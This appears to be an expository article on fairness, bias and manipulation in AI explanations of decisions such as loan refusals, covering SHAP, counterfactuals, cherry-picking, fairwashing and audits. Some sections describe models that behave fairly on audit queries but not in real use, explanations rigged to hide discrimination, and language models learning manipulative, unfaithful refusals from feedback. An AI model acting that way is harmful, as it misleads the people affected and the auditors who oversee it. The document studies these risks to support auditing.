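# Fairness, Bias and Manipulation in AI Explanations Given to People

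## Explanation systems, their readers and the harms at issue

An explanation system is an AI system, or part of one, that gives a person the reasons for a decision, a prediction or a recommendation. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use AI models to score people and cases, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Explanation systems are meant for the people who must act on a model's output or live with it. They are almost as old as applied AI. The medical program MYCIN had a substantial explanation component in the 1970s, which worked from the program's own rules (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Neural networks have no such rules to list, so researchers developed separate methods for probing them from outside. Since the early 2020s, language models have also produced explanations in ordinary prose,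 fitted to the reader.

These explanations can do harm as well as good. They can be less accurate for some groups than for others. They can leave readers with worse judgements and more confidence in them. Whoever controls an explanation can also choose or word it to steer the reader.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and existing debt to score each applicant's chance of repaying from 0 to 1. The average applicant scores 0.70, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.60. The bank refuses one applicant who earns $2,800 a month, still owes money on a car and scores 0.50.

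A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the result. SHAP, a widely used method, bases these numbers on Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average score and adds the applicant's details one at a time. Adding income first takes the score from 0.70 to 0.58, and adding debt then takes it to 0.50. In the opposite order, debt takes the score from 0.70 to 0.64, and income takes it to 0.50. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages the two and gives income a contribution of −0.13 and debt −0.07. Together they account for the full difference of −0.20 between this applicant's score and the average. Twenty inputs would have more than two quintillion possible orders, so for most models the software estimates the average from a sample. As Martens and colleagues point out, two runs with different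 random seeds can therefore give different inputs as the important ones.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision. In this case, it might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly income had been $3,000. This is easier to act on than a pair of decimals, but it discloses the bank's income threshold, which the bank may want to keep secret. The bank might also have approved a smaller car loan, so someone has to choose which of these true explanations the applicant sees.

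A narrative explanation is a prose account, usually written by a language model. For example, a loan applicant might be told, "Your income leaves little room for another monthly payment on top of your car loan. Lenders look for a margin, so that an unexpected bill does not lead to missed payments." The first sentence loosely restates the attribution. The second gives a reason that lenders in general might have, but nothing in the model corresponds to a margin or an unexpected bill. That reason may be true of lending, but it is not evidence of what the model computed. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, two questions that are easily confused here. The answers can differ because a model can predict well from inputs that only correlate with the real causes of default.

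### Where the explanation comes from

In many systems the explainer is a second program. The bank first trains its predictive model on past loans. The explainer then feeds the trained model altered copies of the application, with a higher income, say, or less debt, and records how the score changes. It uses these records to compute attributions or search for a counterfactual. Other explainers fit a simple substitute, such as a weighted sum, to the model's behaviour around the case in question and report the substitute's weights. Researchers call such methods post hoc, because they are applied after the model is trained, and often model-agnostic, because they need only its inputs and outputs and so work with almost any design. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the field responds to the complexity of one system by adding another complex system.

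A language model can then turn the explainer's output into prose. The developer gives it the list of attributions and an instruction to write a short letter, perhaps with a description of each input and of the intended reader. The attributions may already be wrong about what moved the score, and the letter may add errors by reversing a sign, overstating the importance of a minor input or including a cause that is not in the list.

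Some systems have no separate explainer. A bank, for example, might give an application to a language model, which recommends a refusal and then writes out the reasons. The model generates this explanation as it does all its text, word by word from what came before, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the stated reasons produced the recommendation. If the model writes its reasoning before its recommendation, the reasoning can influence the recommendation, but the model may still leave out other influences. Whether the stated reasons match the real ones therefore has to be tested case by case.

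An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output, and its plausibility is how reasonable it sounds to its reader. A letter to an applicant that cites "employment stability" is plausible but unfaithful if the model does not use employment. A letter saying that the score fell because the applicant applied at three in the morning might be faithful but sound absurd.

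### Explanatory AI

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (accepted for publication in September 2026), Meske, Brenne and colleagues argue that explainable AI mostly serves people who check models, and that other readers need something different. They call their alternative Explanatory AI, a design approach in which generative AI gives contextual, adaptive explanations meant to help a person understand and decide, rather than to show how the model computes its output. They distinguish the two approaches on five dimensions.

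| Dimension | Explainable AI | Explanatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show how the model arrived at an output, so that developers and auditors can check it | Show why the output makes sense, so that a reader can decide what to do |
| Communication | Fixed charts and scores | Prose, speech or images, with room for follow-up questions |
| Epistemic stance, or standard of accuracy | Close match to the model's computation | Plausibility in the reader's context, within limits of fidelity and truth |
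| Adaptivity | Much the same output for everyone | Output fitted to expertise, language, culture and disability |
| Cognitive design | Comprehensive detail at once | Essentials first, detail on request |

The contrasts are matters of emphasis, and a single system can do both jobs. In an example from Meske and colleagues, a loan officer keeps a feature-importance report for the regulator and sends the applicant a narrative about the same decision. An explanation's purpose decides its classification, whatever technology produces it. A language model's summary of SHAP values may serve an auditor or a customer. Explanatory AI can even run with no decision model behind it, as a wound-care guide for nurses would. Explanatory AI is so far a proposal based on a literature review and twelve interviews, and users have not yet evaluated the mock-up screens that illustrate it.

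The third row of the table matters most for what follows. Meske and colleagues want such systems to favour "contextual plausibility" over exhaustive algorithmic detail, but a designer who aims for plausibility can no longer take faithfulness for granted. They recognise this danger and hold that plausibility never substitutes for fidelity (their word for faithfulness to whatever the explanation claims to represent), factual truth or validity by professional standards. They accept that an explanation may be less complete because it leaves out computational steps or secondary factors, but they rule out asserting a reason that the underlying model does not support, which is misrepresentation, whatever the stakes.

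That boundary is sensible, but it leaves two hard cases. When a language model explains another system's decision, fidelity refers to the decision model, not to the language model's internal computation. The definition gives no clear guidance when one language model both decides and explains. The second hard case is omission, because an explanation can consist entirely of true statements about the model and still leave out the factor the reader most needs to know. Meske and colleagues leave domain experts and the deploying organisation to decide which factors must always appear. For a refused loan, that organisation is the bank, which may have its own reasons to leave a factor out.

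### What readers bring to an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reports four findings about how people habitually use explanations.

People ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. Having eight legs is a good answer to why a program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, but the number of legs can't explain why it chose fly over beetle, because both have six. A refused applicant may likewise want to know why the bank refused rather than approved the application, or why it refused them but approved a colleague on the same salary, and these questions can have different answers.

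People also select which causes to mention when they explain an event. Kahneman and Tversky used a story about a fatal car crash that is only a few paragraphs long, yet its causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes, and nobody recites them all. Among other biases, people favor abnormal events and deliberate acts. For example, faulty seals seem to explain why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, while oxygen in the atmosphere does not, even though the explosion needed both.

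One of the remaining two findings is that causes satisfy people more than statistics do. For example, a student who got 50% on an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about 50% too. The other is that explanation is social, in that the explainer fits it to what they think the other person already believes.

People tend to prefer explanations that cite few causes and agree with what they already believe. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to three separate ailments. They may simply have recognized that one cause was more likely than three coincidences, so the psychologist Tania Lombrozo ran a similar study with illnesses and told some participants how common each illness was, using figures that made separate causes more likely. The preference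 for a single cause weakened but did not disappear. In another study, participants rated an unfamiliar claim from psychology as more probable after listing observations it could explain, which suggests that explaining also strengthens belief.

Most of these habits are reasonable, since a busy person can often use only a short, selective answer. But the qualities that make people like an explanation are largely separate from those that make it faithful. For example, a credit model that adds up small effects from forty inputs has no single striking cause to report, but a letter that names one will please the reader more.

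Attention and working memory also limit what readers understand. Readers who face every attribution, interval and uncertainty estimate at once can understand less than they would from a shorter account, an effect that Meske and colleagues call the transparency-comprehension paradox. When checking takes effort, people fall back on cues. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 cognitive biases that matter for the design of AI systems. They include framing, where the wording changes a fact's apparent value; anchoring, where an early reference point pulls later estimates towards it; and the halo effect, where one good quality makes people judge unrelated ones more favourably. The paper also cites earlier work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who observed that many users decide whether to trust a machine by rule of thumb rather than by using the explanation. They may, for example,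 trust a machine that sounds confident or authoritative. People differ in how much they rely on such rules, and psychologists use a questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys and engages in effortful thinking. Most of the biases in *BIASeD* come from studies of people dealing with other people or with objects, and Gulati and colleagues treat it as an open question how strongly each one operates when people deal with machines.

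The same text can also be good for one reader and useless to another, depending first on the reader's role and goal. A developer wants to find faults in the model, a loan officer wants to know whether to override it, and an applicant wants to know what to do next. Stakes matter as well, since an error in a film recommendation may waste an evening, while an error in a loan decision can lead to the loss of a home. Language also matters, because an applicant who reads the letter explaining a decision in a second language may miss a crucial caveat. Discussions of good design most easily neglect the reader's power to contest an explanation or the decision behind it. An auditor who doubts an explanation can ask for the data and a developer can rerun the model, but an applicant usually has only the letter to judge whether there are grounds for appeal.

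### Unequal explanations

Explanations are most clearly unequal when they match the model better for some people than for others. Suppose an explainer's simple substitute reproduces the model's decision for 95 of 100 men and 85 of 100 women. This difference of 10 percentage points is a fidelity gap, and the women are more likely to receive reasons that do not apply to them. The groups compared usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Even with that attribute deleted from the data, the model may still use a proxy, an input such as a postcode that is not protected but correlates with an attribute that is.

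Unequal explanations differ from unequal decisions, which are often measured by comparing false positive rates between groups. Among people who would have repaid a loan, the false positive rate is the share the lender wrongly flags as likely to default. If the lender wrongly flags 30 of 100 such people in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the false positive rate difference is 15 percentage points. A model with that gap can still have perfectly faithful explanations for everybody, and explanations can fail one group even when the model has no gap. Researchers can also calculate the difference for people who decide with and without an explanation, to see whether explanations narrow or widen the gap.

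### Distorted judgement without intent

An explanation can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Martens and colleagues describe an illusion of understanding, in which readers believe they understand a model's logic when it is still too complex for them. Hindsight makes this worse, because people who have read the explanation wrongly believe they could have predicted the output. In a hypothetical example they give, a judge rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists unstable employment and a criminal record as the most important features, although the model predicted a low risk of reoffending.

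Researchers usually look for this harm in people's reliance, or whether they follow the AI's recommendation. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. The credit officer in another of these examples underrelies: unable to make sense of 20 SHAP values, the officer ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

Underreliance and overreliance need separate counts. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the officer follows 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Underreliance is then 5% and overreliance 60%, and the officer decides 84 cases correctly by following 76 right recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones. If every recommendation came with a persuasive explanation, the officer might follow all 80 right ones and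 18 of the wrong ones. Reliance would rise from 88 cases to 98, which a report on user trust could present as success, but overreliance would rise to 90% and correct decisions would fall to 82.

### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. Its usual opposite is rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. There is little agreement beyond that contrast. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sets out several rival accounts, and which explanations count as manipulative depends on the account used.

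In a case adapted from Martens and colleagues, the bank's model also uses gender, and two counterfactuals are true of a woman who was refused a loan: the bank would have approved her if she had earned more and asked for a smaller loan, and it would have approved her if she had been a man. The bank sends her only the counterfactual about income, in a letter that is entirely accurate. This is fairwashing, which means presenting an unfair model as fair by selecting or constructing an explanation.

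If manipulation must bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the letter is not manipulative, because the applicant reads it and thinks about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a more workable version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The letter is manipulative under this definition, because the applicant cannot see what the bank left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding. The standard objection is that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are done openly. A bank that warned applicants that appeals annoy the credit committee would also be hiding nothing. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad,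 because it would include dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery look instead at the state of mind it produces, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing. The gender case fits this account well because the letter fixes the applicant's attention on her income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that selecting which accurate information to present might manipulate, so a letter could be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true.

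Many of these definitions also require intent, which makes them hard to apply to automated explanations. If the bank trained its language model on customers' ratings, the model could learn to write soothing refusals that few people appeal, without anyone having planned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen when a model imitates human text that contains manipulation, or when it is trained on feedback such as approval or clicks, which manipulation can increase. Under a definition that strictly requires intent, the result is a regrettable side effect rather than manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that someone intends to reach a goal and is reckless about the means. A bank that wanted fewer complaints and never asked how it got them could meet that description.

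One might also look for intent in the system itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, a definition that implies nothing about minds. Some formal tests of this require access to the system's aims and its model of the world, which are hard to inspect in a language model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers a legal way around this problem. It argues that one can impute intent to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or, much as in negligence law, the foreseeable effects.

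Effect-based accounts define manipulation by the harm it causes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the European Union's AI Act mainly takes this approach, since its ban applies only where a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. On this view, the soothing refusals could count as manipulation if applicants lost a great deal by not appealing, whatever anyone intended, and the fairwashing letter might not count if it was never likely to do its reader much harm. But harm alone cannot define manipulation, because honest mistakes can also cause harm. Hardly anyone would call it manipulation if a faulty SHAP estimate led someone to pay off the wrong debt. The Act accordingly names manipulative techniques as well as harm.

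Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm. In their account, manipulation always causes process harm, the subversion of someone's reasoning, and may also cause outcome harm, which is damage to the person's interests. In experiments with 10,101 participants, they measured how often a language model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict their success. The same model can therefore score differently on a test that counts manipulative passages and a test that measures changes in belief or behaviour.

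## Formal analysis: many accurate explanations for one decision

The sender of a letter explaining an automated decision can steer the reader without writing a false sentence, because most such decisions have many accurate explanations and someone has to choose among them. Some of these choices are easy to see, such as which counterfactual a bank sends, but many are technical settings that the reader never hears about.

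### The reference point behind an attribution

The refused applicant in the earlier example had only two inputs, so SHAP averaged over two orders. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's own values, so the difference on the right is the change in score when input i joins them. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula is thus the average effect of adding input i, taken over every order.

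It leaves open which stand-in values to use for the inputs outside S, which are needed because a model cannot run with an input missing. The simplest solution, described in *The Explanation Game* (2019), is to take them from a reference, such as an average customer.

The effect of that choice is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Replacing the reference value r of one input with the applicant's value x changes the score by w × (x − r), where w is the input's weight. The other inputs don't affect this change, so it is the same whatever order the inputs are replaced in, and the average over those orders is also w × (x − r).

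Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + 3 × tenure, with income in thousands of dollars a month and tenure in years at the current job. An applicant with an income of 3 and a tenure of 2 scores 12, which is too low. The lender could compare her with the average approved applicant in her city or in the whole country.

| Reference (income, tenure) | Reference score | Income's contribution | Tenure's contribution | Total |
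|---|---|---|---|---|
| City average (5, 3) | 19 | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 | 3 × (2 − 3) = −3 | −7 |
| National average (4, 5) | 23 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 | 3 × (2 − 5) = −9 | −11 |

Income is the main reason for her low score when she is compared with the city average, but tenure is the main reason, by a wide margin, if the lender uses the national average instead. Both calculations are correct, and the lender chooses which average to use.

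Miller's finding that people ask contrastive questions helps explain this. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. The reference sets the alternative, so changing it changes the question and the correct answer. The applicant may not know which question the lender has answered. If gender were also an input, comparing a woman only with other women would give gender a contribution of zero, however large its weight. That would explain why the lender refused her when it approved other women, which is a legitimate question but perhaps not the one she asked.

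When inputs are correlated, the explanation also depends on how missing inputs are filled in. Suppose a model's score is monthly income in thousands of dollars, and the model never reads gender. Half the applicants are men, who earn 5 on average, and half are women, who earn 3 on average. One applicant is a woman who earns 3, so her score is 1 below the average of 4. One convention fills in missing inputs from all applicants. Learning her gender then does not change the expected score, and income gets the whole difference of −1. The other convention fills in missing inputs only from applicants who share the values already known. Learning that she is a woman then lowers the expected score from 4 to 3 before her income is known. Averaged over both orders of revealing the inputs, gender and income get −0.5 each.

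Both conventions are in use. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) uses applicants at large because that method is more common, though it calls the alternative more natural. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines SHAP by that alternative. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which dependence between inputs causes disagreement even over an input that enters the model linearly. For the same model and applicant, an auditor looking for gender in the attributions would find it under only one of the two conventions.

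More computing power does not make Shapley methods agree. *The Explanation Game* found significant differences between them even when it calculated every value exactly. Researchers call the wider pattern of conflicting explanations the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.) The paper rightly cautions that methods with different references compute different quantities, so their disagreement does not show that either is broken. That should reassure developers more than applicants, who get one list and are not told what quantity it measures.

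The choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can still have different attributions, depending on the type of model. A lender with two equally accurate models can therefore have two sets of reasons to choose from, even before it chooses an explanation method.

### Choosing which change to mention

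Counterfactuals explain a decision, while attributions explain a score, as Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*. In their hiring example, a candidate would have got an interview if the CV had included the programming language Python, although SHAP ranks Python below several other features. Both explanations are accurate, but only the counterfactual shows the candidate what to change.

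A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision. Its measure of size might be the number of inputs that change, the total distance they move, or how closely the changed data resembles that of real customers. These measures often lead to different explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows the results of competing algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changes only the applicant's bank account, another changes only the figure for other investments, and a third changes all fourteen recorded features, including sex. By switching algorithms, a lender could include any feature it liked in the explanation, or leave most of them out.

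In the original version of the gender case, by Martens and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant that approval would have required an income above $3,000, ten more years in the job and a loan $100,000 smaller, although being male would have been enough. Counterfactuals are commonly required to be irreducible, meaning that no part of the change would be enough by itself. An explanation listing all three changes can meet this requirement and still be the wrong one to give the applicant.

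Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) formally define this practice in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They start with the set of explanations that the provider's models and methods can produce for a person, and a utility function that ranks them. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not at the top of that ranking. So the bank above has cherry-picked if its own rule ranks explanations with fewer changes higher.

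However, the definition depends on the rule, and a provider can announce the rule after seeing the candidate explanations. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, the rejected applicant is a 30-year-old woman in a temporary job who earns €25,000. The model would approve a man of the same age in the same type of job who earned €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job who earned €26,000. The man is closer to the applicant by number of changed inputs (two against three), but the woman is closer by distance when each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (1.025 against 1.044). Both measures are standard. A bank that sees both candidate explanations before announcing the distance rule can therefore give the one that omits gender and show that it ranked first.

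Goethals and colleagues list motives for choosing one accurate explanation over another, including concealing discrimination, avoiding blame, promoting a belief and making money. A provider might suggest an easy change to applicants it wants to keep, and give everyone else accurate advice they have little hope of following, such as to raise their income by a large amount. It could do this even if the underlying model were entirely fair. Greene and colleagues propose selling advertisements alongside explanations, so that the candidate who lacked Python would see an offer for a Python course. They warn that such a market would reward providers for choosing the explanations that advertisers pay most for. Some motives are benign, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce a stereotype, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision alone.

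### Seven causes of bad explanations

Cherry-picking is one of seven root causes of bad explanations that Martens and colleagues identify, each with an example from credit.

| Cause | What is wrong with the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | It does not match the model or the data | It cites job stability, which the model does not use |
| Irrelevant | It does not suit the context or the reader's needs | It lists every feature, though most had no effect |
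| Unstable | It varies between runs on the same case | Two runs name different important features |
| Incoherent | It is unclear, or conflicts with the reader's beliefs without saying why | A lay applicant receives raw SHAP values |
| Revealing | It exposes personal or proprietary information | It gives away the bank's income threshold |
| Unnecessary | It goes beyond what the reader needs | It ranks 100 features when $200 more income would have been enough |
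| Cherry-picked | It leaves out contrary or sensitive evidence | It omits the counterfactual about gender |

Only the first of these necessarily puts a false statement in front of the reader, so even a thorough faithfulness check can pass explanations with any of the other faults. This is why, the argument goes, a provider can serve its own interests and remain technically correct. Several explanations meet the method's standard and no other rule specifies which one the reader must get, so the provider complies whichever it sends. Martens and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a carmaker that blames an accident on poor roads and human error, both real factors, but never mentions that its automated vehicle braked late.

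In ordinary language, an answer to "why" that omits the decisive factor does not seem correct. But this objection depends on a definition of "decisive", and for a model with correlated inputs there may be no unique definition. Goethals and colleagues go further and say that a "true internal reason" for a model's decision generally does not exist. The weak point in the provider's defence is therefore that it depends on there being no rule about which explanation to send. If a regulator or an industry standard set such a rule, sending a different explanation would be a plain violation.

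### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term in its title. An explanation can closely match a discriminatory model's decisions and still make the model look fair to someone who sees only the explanation.

An explanation can match most of a lender's decisions and still hide unequal treatment. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and offers a simple substitute model as its explanation. The substitute could agree with 180 of the 200 decisions, a fidelity of 90%, yet approve 50 men and 50 women, so the gap of 20 percentage points would not appear in the explanation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such substitutes also work for people outside the group whose decisions they were made to explain, and that they can carry over to other models. A lender could therefore reuse one to justify later decisions.

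Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a related result about the model itself in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. For any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but has almost any desired explanation. This is possible because many explanation methods depend on how a model would respond to data unlike any real case, and ordinary performance tests do not constrain those responses. The theorem bounds the average squared error between the actual and the desired explanation by d/D, where D is the number of inputs and d is the number of independent directions in which real data vary. For images with many thousands of pixels, this bound can be very small. For a loan form with twenty inputs that are all informative, d is close to D and the theorem guarantees little, although Anders and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small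 credit example. They also propose a modified way of computing explanations that is much harder to manipulate.

An understated gap can arise without dishonesty. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues prove in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) that an imperfect substitute for an unfair model will normally understate the unfairness even if its errors are equally common in both groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the substitute reproduces 95% of the approvals and wrongly approves 5% of the refusals in each group. The substitute then approves 59% of men and 41% of women, a gap of 18 points instead of 20. In general, the shortfall is Δ × (1 + F − T), where Δ is the model's gap, T is the share of approvals the substitute reproduces and F is the share of refusals it turns into approvals.

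Deliberate fairwashing leaves a different pattern of errors. The substitute with equal approval rates has to refuse some men the lender approved and approve some women the lender refused, so its errors run in opposite directions for the two groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector that checks for this difference using only the two models' predictions. In their simulation, a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it could no longer get the apparent gap below 10%.

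### Conditional invariance and what it can certify

Popoola and Sheppard try to say what a fair explanation would be. Let X be a person's data, E(X) the explanation that person gets, A the protected attribute and R the features relevant to the task, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. Explanations are fair if

P(E(X) ∈ B | R = r, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ B | R = r, A = b)

for all groups a and b, all values r and every set B of possible explanations. In plain words, people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same range of explanations in the same proportions, whichever group they belong to. Popoola and Sheppard call this conditional invariance. Their illustration is a pair of applicants who differ only in group and both get a loan, where the explanation penalises one more heavily for debt and credits the other more generously for income. A comparison of approval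 rates would not detect this.

The definition captures something that outcome measures miss, but it has odd consequences. A bank that sends everyone the sentence "You did not meet our criteria" satisfies it. If a model treats women worse, a faithful explanation will differ between men and women and so count as unfair, while a fairwashed one passes. Conditional invariance therefore makes sense only if explanations must also be faithful. Someone must also decide which features are relevant. If income is a proxy for gender, the definition excludes it from R, and almost any explanation that mentions income may then fail.

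Popoola and Sheppard also claim that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying fairness. Their proposition covers methods that have access only to a model's inputs and outputs. They say that any such method will give identical explanations for some pair of models, one that satisfies conditional invariance and one that violates it. The proof uses a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants.

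The proposition does not quite fit the definition. Conditional invariance is a property of explanations, so if two models produce the same explanation for every person, either both satisfy it or neither does. The proof supports a weaker claim, that fair-looking explanations do not establish that the deployed model is fair. This claim is true and important, but the fairwashing papers had already shown something close to it.

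The proof also assumes that the model can produce different outputs in an audit than in real use. This is realistic when the auditor's queries look artificial, as they often do with SHAP and similar methods, or when the company knows who is asking. It is less realistic if the auditor draws real decisions at random from the lender's records and reruns them. If 1% of decisions came out differently in the audit, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. This check cannot prove how the model treats every possible applicant, but neither can most audits. Because such a check is possible, "structurally incapable" is too strong as a guide to practice.

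Some of the survey's supporting citations are also weaker than they look:

- Its introduction credits Anders and colleagues with proving that no axiomatic post hoc method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The survey itself later describes that work as specific attacks and not a universal theorem, which is accurate. The theorem covers methods that use a network's gradients or internal layers, so it is also poor support for a claim about methods that see only inputs and outputs.
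- It lists Shamsabadi and colleagues under "detection impossibility". They prove that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate completely, and then present a detector that works in their tests.
- It says that Begley and colleagues found less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients in healthcare. Their experiments predict income and reoffending, and they propose a way of explaining unfairness. Evidence of measured fidelity gaps has to come from elsewhere.

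The work of Begley and colleagues counts somewhat against the survey's pessimism. They changed the quantity that Shapley values divide up, from an individual's score to the difference in average predictions between two groups, so that the contributions of all inputs add up to that difference. To test this, they retrained an income model until its output no longer depended on sex. The contribution of sex correctly fell to zero, but the new model agreed with the old one in more than 98% of test cases, and the gap between the sexes only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship had risen instead. Looking at the contribution of sex alone would therefore have been misleading, while the total showed that most of the gap remained. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds a statistical test for such contributions and traces gender unfairness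 in census income data to age, working hours and marital status. Post hoc analysis can thus establish something about group outcomes if the analyst has data on whole groups and honest access to the model, but a single applicant has neither.

### Three replies

Many critics conclude that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read directly. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a second model which matched a black box completely would make the black box interpretable, so any post hoc explanation of a real black box is unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They prefer interpretable models or, where none is available, expert verification of outputs. Their argument is strong against substitute models but weaker against counterfactuals, because anyone with access can run the model and confirm that a higher income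 would have led to approval. A simple model also still leaves the provider free to choose among explanations. The lender's score of 2 × income + 3 × tenure is about as interpretable as a model can be, yet it still produced two different main reasons. Interpretability helps when the applicant or an auditor gets the weights as well as the letter, since they can then try other references.

A more direct remedy is to fix the method, its settings and the reference before anyone sees the results. Hinns and colleagues favour this because cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards. They used a common counterfactual method on census income data and compared normal runs with runs that were barred from changing sensitive features. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average than the normal ones, so a quality score would not have revealed the restriction. In another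 test, an auditor who had the provider's full stated procedure found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. The auditor had to check 100 cases to find the eight in which the provider had sent a worse explanation than its rule required. Publishing the procedure is not enough, because the provider may have tried several and disclosed the most convenient one.

For that reason the rule should come from outside the company, and Hinns and colleagues suggest common standards for each sector, such as banking. The rule's content matters as much as its timing, because a bank could commit years ahead to a rule that leaves gender out of every explanation, follow it faithfully, and never tell applicants whether gender affected their decisions.

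Direct access for auditors would remove some of the obstacles in Popoola and Sheppard's argument, since an auditor who can inspect the deployed model need not trust its answers to queries. But the gradient explanations that Anders and colleagues manipulated already require access to the model's internals, so an auditor who used that access only to produce the same explanations could still be misled. Even with full access, an auditor cannot see explanations that the provider generated and deleted. Independent records can partly make up for this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) simulates companies that alter their decisions to pass a fairness audit, and looks for inconsistencies with a second source of data. The detection rate was 80% for one technique and 57% for another.

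This evidence shows what is possible, but it does not measure how many lenders choose a reference or a counterfactual in their own favour. The algebra holds for any linear model, and the fairwashing experiments used models that researchers had built to mislead, mostly on public datasets. Greene and colleagues noted in 2023 that consumer-facing uses of these methods were still rare, so there were few cases to count. The most telling evidence would be the explanations that a provider considered but did not send.

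## Audits of explanations for predictive models

Auditors can look for unequal explanations without recruiting people to read them. They usually train a model on a public dataset that records sex or race, run an explainer on the model's predictions and score the explanations separately for each group. Most of these audits have covered feature attributions and substitute models. The first to cover narrative explanations appeared in November 2026.

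### How an average hides a fidelity gap

When an explainer fits a simple substitute to a model, its fidelity is the average agreement between the two:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of people, B(xᵢ) is the model's decision about person i, E(xᵢ) is the substitute's decision about that person, and L measures how well the two decisions agree. In the simplest version, L is 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they differ, so fidelity is the share of the model's decisions that the substitute reproduces.

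If the substitute reproduces 95% of the decisions about a group of 900 people and 75% of those about a group of 100, it matches 855 + 75 = 930 of the 1,000 decisions, and a vendor could truthfully advertise 93% fidelity. But one in four people in the smaller group would get an explanation based on a substitute that produces a different decision from the one being explained.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed two measures of such a gap in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The maximum fidelity gap from average is the overall fidelity minus that of the worst-served group, which is 93 − 75 = 18 percentage points in this example. The mean fidelity gap among groups is the average difference over all pairs of groups, which for two groups is 95 − 75 = 20 points. The first measure depends on group sizes. With 500 people in each group, the average would be 85% and the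 gap from average only 10 points, although fidelity for the second group would still be 75%.

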